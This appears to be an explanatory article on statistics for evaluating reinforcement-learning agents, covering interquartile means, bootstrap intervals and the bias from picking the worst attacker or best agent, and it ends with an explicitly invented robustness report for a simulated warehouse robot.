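Scores from several tasks need a summary that one unusual result can't dominate. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 10, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 500, the interquartile mean is 95, the average of the middle four. The ordinary mean is 126, mostly because of the 500. The median is also 95 here, but it generally needs more runs to detect a given improvement.

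They obtain the uncertainty by bootstrapping:

1. For each task, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random from those runs, with repeats allowed.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing separately for each task keeps an easy game from replacing a hard one in the sample.

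Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with little training time, using 100 runs of each of five algorithms. Published figures based on a few runs had ranked OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggested the opposite. CURL's lead over DER came from a scoring rule that used maximum instead of final performance. Under that rule, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

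Other published improvements became uncertain:

- On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although M-IQN's inventors had claimed a better median.
- On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.
- On Procgen, a set of 16 games, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game, despite a claimed improvement.

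Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equally good. An interval for the difference between them is a better test.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when there are few runs. For example, if five agents have returns of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100, the bootstrap interval for their mean is 940 to 1,060, while the usual formula for small samples from a normal distribution gives 902 to 1,098. Five runs are also too few to tell how bad a rare run might be.

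Estimates of how many runs are enough differ. Agarwal and colleagues found that confidence intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game on Atari 100k. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Position* that equal weighting of tasks needs at least 100 runs per task, although their graph's caption gives 50. The two results don't contradict each other, because Jordan, White and colleagues required the intervals for all eight of their algorithms to be right at once and used means, which are more sensitive to rare failures.

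The interquartile mean is a poor choice for detecting rare failures because it tends to discard them. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN agents failed badly on a simple task called PuddleWorld. Ten training runs have a 60% chance of including no such agent, and if one did appear, the interquartile mean would probably exclude it.

The same objection applies to attacked episodes. In the study with 2,328 attackers per agent, Andam and colleagues took the interquartile mean of each attacker's 1,000 episodes and then the lowest of these means. If a robot under attack falls at once in 20% of episodes and earns 4,000 in the others, the mean return is 3,200 but the interquartile mean is still 4,000. The interquartile mean can also be too low. Their SA-Reg agent for Walker2d has a lowest return of 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so it probably did much better in some of those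 episodes. Evaluators should use the ordinary mean for each attacker and report the worst episodes separately.

### The lowest of many results is too low

Suppose 100 attackers are all equally strong and leave the agent a true return of 1,000. The evaluator runs a few episodes against each, so every estimate has a standard error of 50. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the lowest is almost certainly too low. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its expected value is

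true return − c · SE, with c = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where n is the number of attackers and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. For 100 attackers, c is 2.51, so the lowest estimate will be near 1,000 − 2.51 × 50 = 875. The agent appears to lose 125 points more than any of these attackers can take from it.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this bias for decisions in general. They found a bias of 0.85 standard errors for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten, values reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The bias shrinks if some options are better than others, because the one with the best estimate is then more likely to be the best. It also shrinks if the errors are positively correlated, as they may be when all attackers face the same starting states.

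An ordinary confidence interval around the lowest result doesn't account for that result having been selected because it was the lowest. In simulations from *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), 90% intervals for the winner of several equal candidates contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to choose the attacker on one set of episodes and measure it on another. In the example, the chosen attacker's result on new episodes will be near 1,000, with an interval of ±98 if the number of episodes stays the same. Choosing the attacker with the lowest result was still reasonable, since only the estimate was biased. Some of the bias returns if the evaluator reruns the five best attackers and again reports the lowest result.

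"Fresh" has to mean new random seeds. Mohan and colleagues' RoAd-RL library computes each episode's seed from the experiment's seed and the episode's number, so rerunning the command with the same experiment seed would repeat the random conditions of the search.

The size of the bias depends on the number of episodes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) used 20 episodes per evaluation and about seventy training runs to find its strongest attacker. If returns have a standard deviation of 500 across episodes and seventy attackers are equally strong, the lowest result will be about 265 points too low. With 1,000 episodes per evaluation, it will be about 38 points too low.

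For a deterministic image classifier, taking the worst result over many attacks adds no error from chance, because an adversarial image that fools the model once will fool it every time. With a randomised defence, an image may fool the model only by chance, so adversarial images need retesting with new random draws.

### Choosing the best agent errs the other way

Evaluators often train several agents and report the one that did best under attack. If ten agents all have a true return of 1,000 under attack and each estimate has a standard error of 50, the highest estimate will average about 1,077. Andam and colleagues chose agents this way and describe no second test on fresh episodes.

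The two errors don't reliably cancel. If ten equally good agents each face 100 equally strong attackers, and the evaluator reports the highest of the ten lowest returns, the result will be about 900 instead of 1,000. With more agents, fewer attackers or real differences between them, the result could be too high.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that choosing training settings separately for each task overstates performance when the choice is based on ten or fewer runs. The bias grows with the number of settings tried, so methods with more settings to tune benefit more.

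Fresh episodes correct the estimate for the chosen agent but not for its training method, because the agent may have come from a lucky run. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. To support a claim about a method, the evaluator should therefore fix the settings, train new agents, and find new attackers for each.

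### A specimen report

The following example is invented, including all the numbers and the agent, a simulated warehouse robot called Porter. The intervals are at the 95% level and come from 1,000 episodes that were not used to choose the agent or the attackers.

| Line | Invented result for Porter |
|---|---|
| Claim | One fixed agent. The attacker knows its weights and the true state, and may change every normalised sensor reading by up to ε |
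| Choice of agent | Highest clean return of five, before any attack |
| Return without attack | 912 ± 6. A robot that ignores its sensors earns 180 |
| Random sensor noise | 905 ± 7 at ε = 0.05, 884 ± 9 at ε = 0.10 |
| Per-step gradient attack | 861 ± 11 at ε = 0.05, 702 ± 17 at ε = 0.10 |
| Strongest learned adversary | 741 ± 16 at ε = 0.05, 388 ± 20 at ε = 0.10 |
| Changed floor friction, lowest on a grid | 871 ± 10 within 20% of normal, 640 ± 18 within 50% |
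| Worst sensor attack, search and retest | 341 over 50 episodes in the search, 388 ± 20 on fresh episodes |
| Tail risk, worst 10% of episodes | 690 without attack, 12 under the worst sensor attack |
| Collisions in 1,000 episodes | 0 without attack, 212 under the worst sensor attack |
| Cost of the attack at ε = 0.10 | 300 attackers and 180 CPU-hours. Lowest search result 402 after 100 attackers, 345 after 200, 341 after 300 |
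| Agent trained against the worst sensor attack | 846 ± 12 under that attack |
| The other four agents, each with new attackers | 95, 240, 455 and 520 at ε = 0.10 |
| Not tested | Camera images, hostile vehicles, combined changes, ε above 0.10. No certificate |

The claim should match the threat the reader is worried about. If a real attacker could reach only one sensor, these results may be too pessimistic. Choosing Porter by its clean return is acceptable because the evaluators remeasured that return on new episodes.

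The clean return is hard to interpret without a baseline, which here is the return of 180 for a robot that ignores its sensors. Porter's return under attack is 388, well above that baseline, so the robot still does part of its job.

Under sensor changes, returns fall as ε grows. The learned adversary does more damage than the gradient attack, which does more than noise, as expected if the attacks work. The friction results belong to a different threat model, so a reader shouldn't average them with the others. They are useful only if the real floor's friction stays within the tested range.

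The gap between 341 and 388 is about one standard error of the search result, so chance could easily explain it. Readers should use 388, which is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and should be suspicious of a report that gives only the search result.

The tail-risk line shows that Porter earns almost nothing in the worst tenth of attacked episodes, which can't be seen from the average of 388. Porter had no collisions in 1,000 episodes without attack, but this doesn't prove that normal operation is safe, because a true collision rate of 0.3% would still give that result about one time in twenty.

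The line reporting the compute used helps readers judge how thorough the search was. The lowest result hardly changed over the last 100 attackers, which suggests that more attackers of the same kinds would add little. If it had still been falling quickly, the evaluators would have stopped too early. The compute used also gives an idea of who could mount the attack, and most would-be attackers could afford to rent 180 CPU-hours.

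The agent trained against the attack earns 846, so the task was still possible and Porter's loss is due to its own weakness. Porter's 388 and the results for the other four agents average 340 ± 213, so the training method might produce a much better or a much worse robot next time. This average matters to anyone who wants to use the method, but not to a buyer who will use only Porter.

The last line lists conditions that were not tested, so their risks can't be assumed to be minor. Porter should be tested around other vehicles before anyone relies on the 388 in a warehouse where it would share the floor with forklifts.
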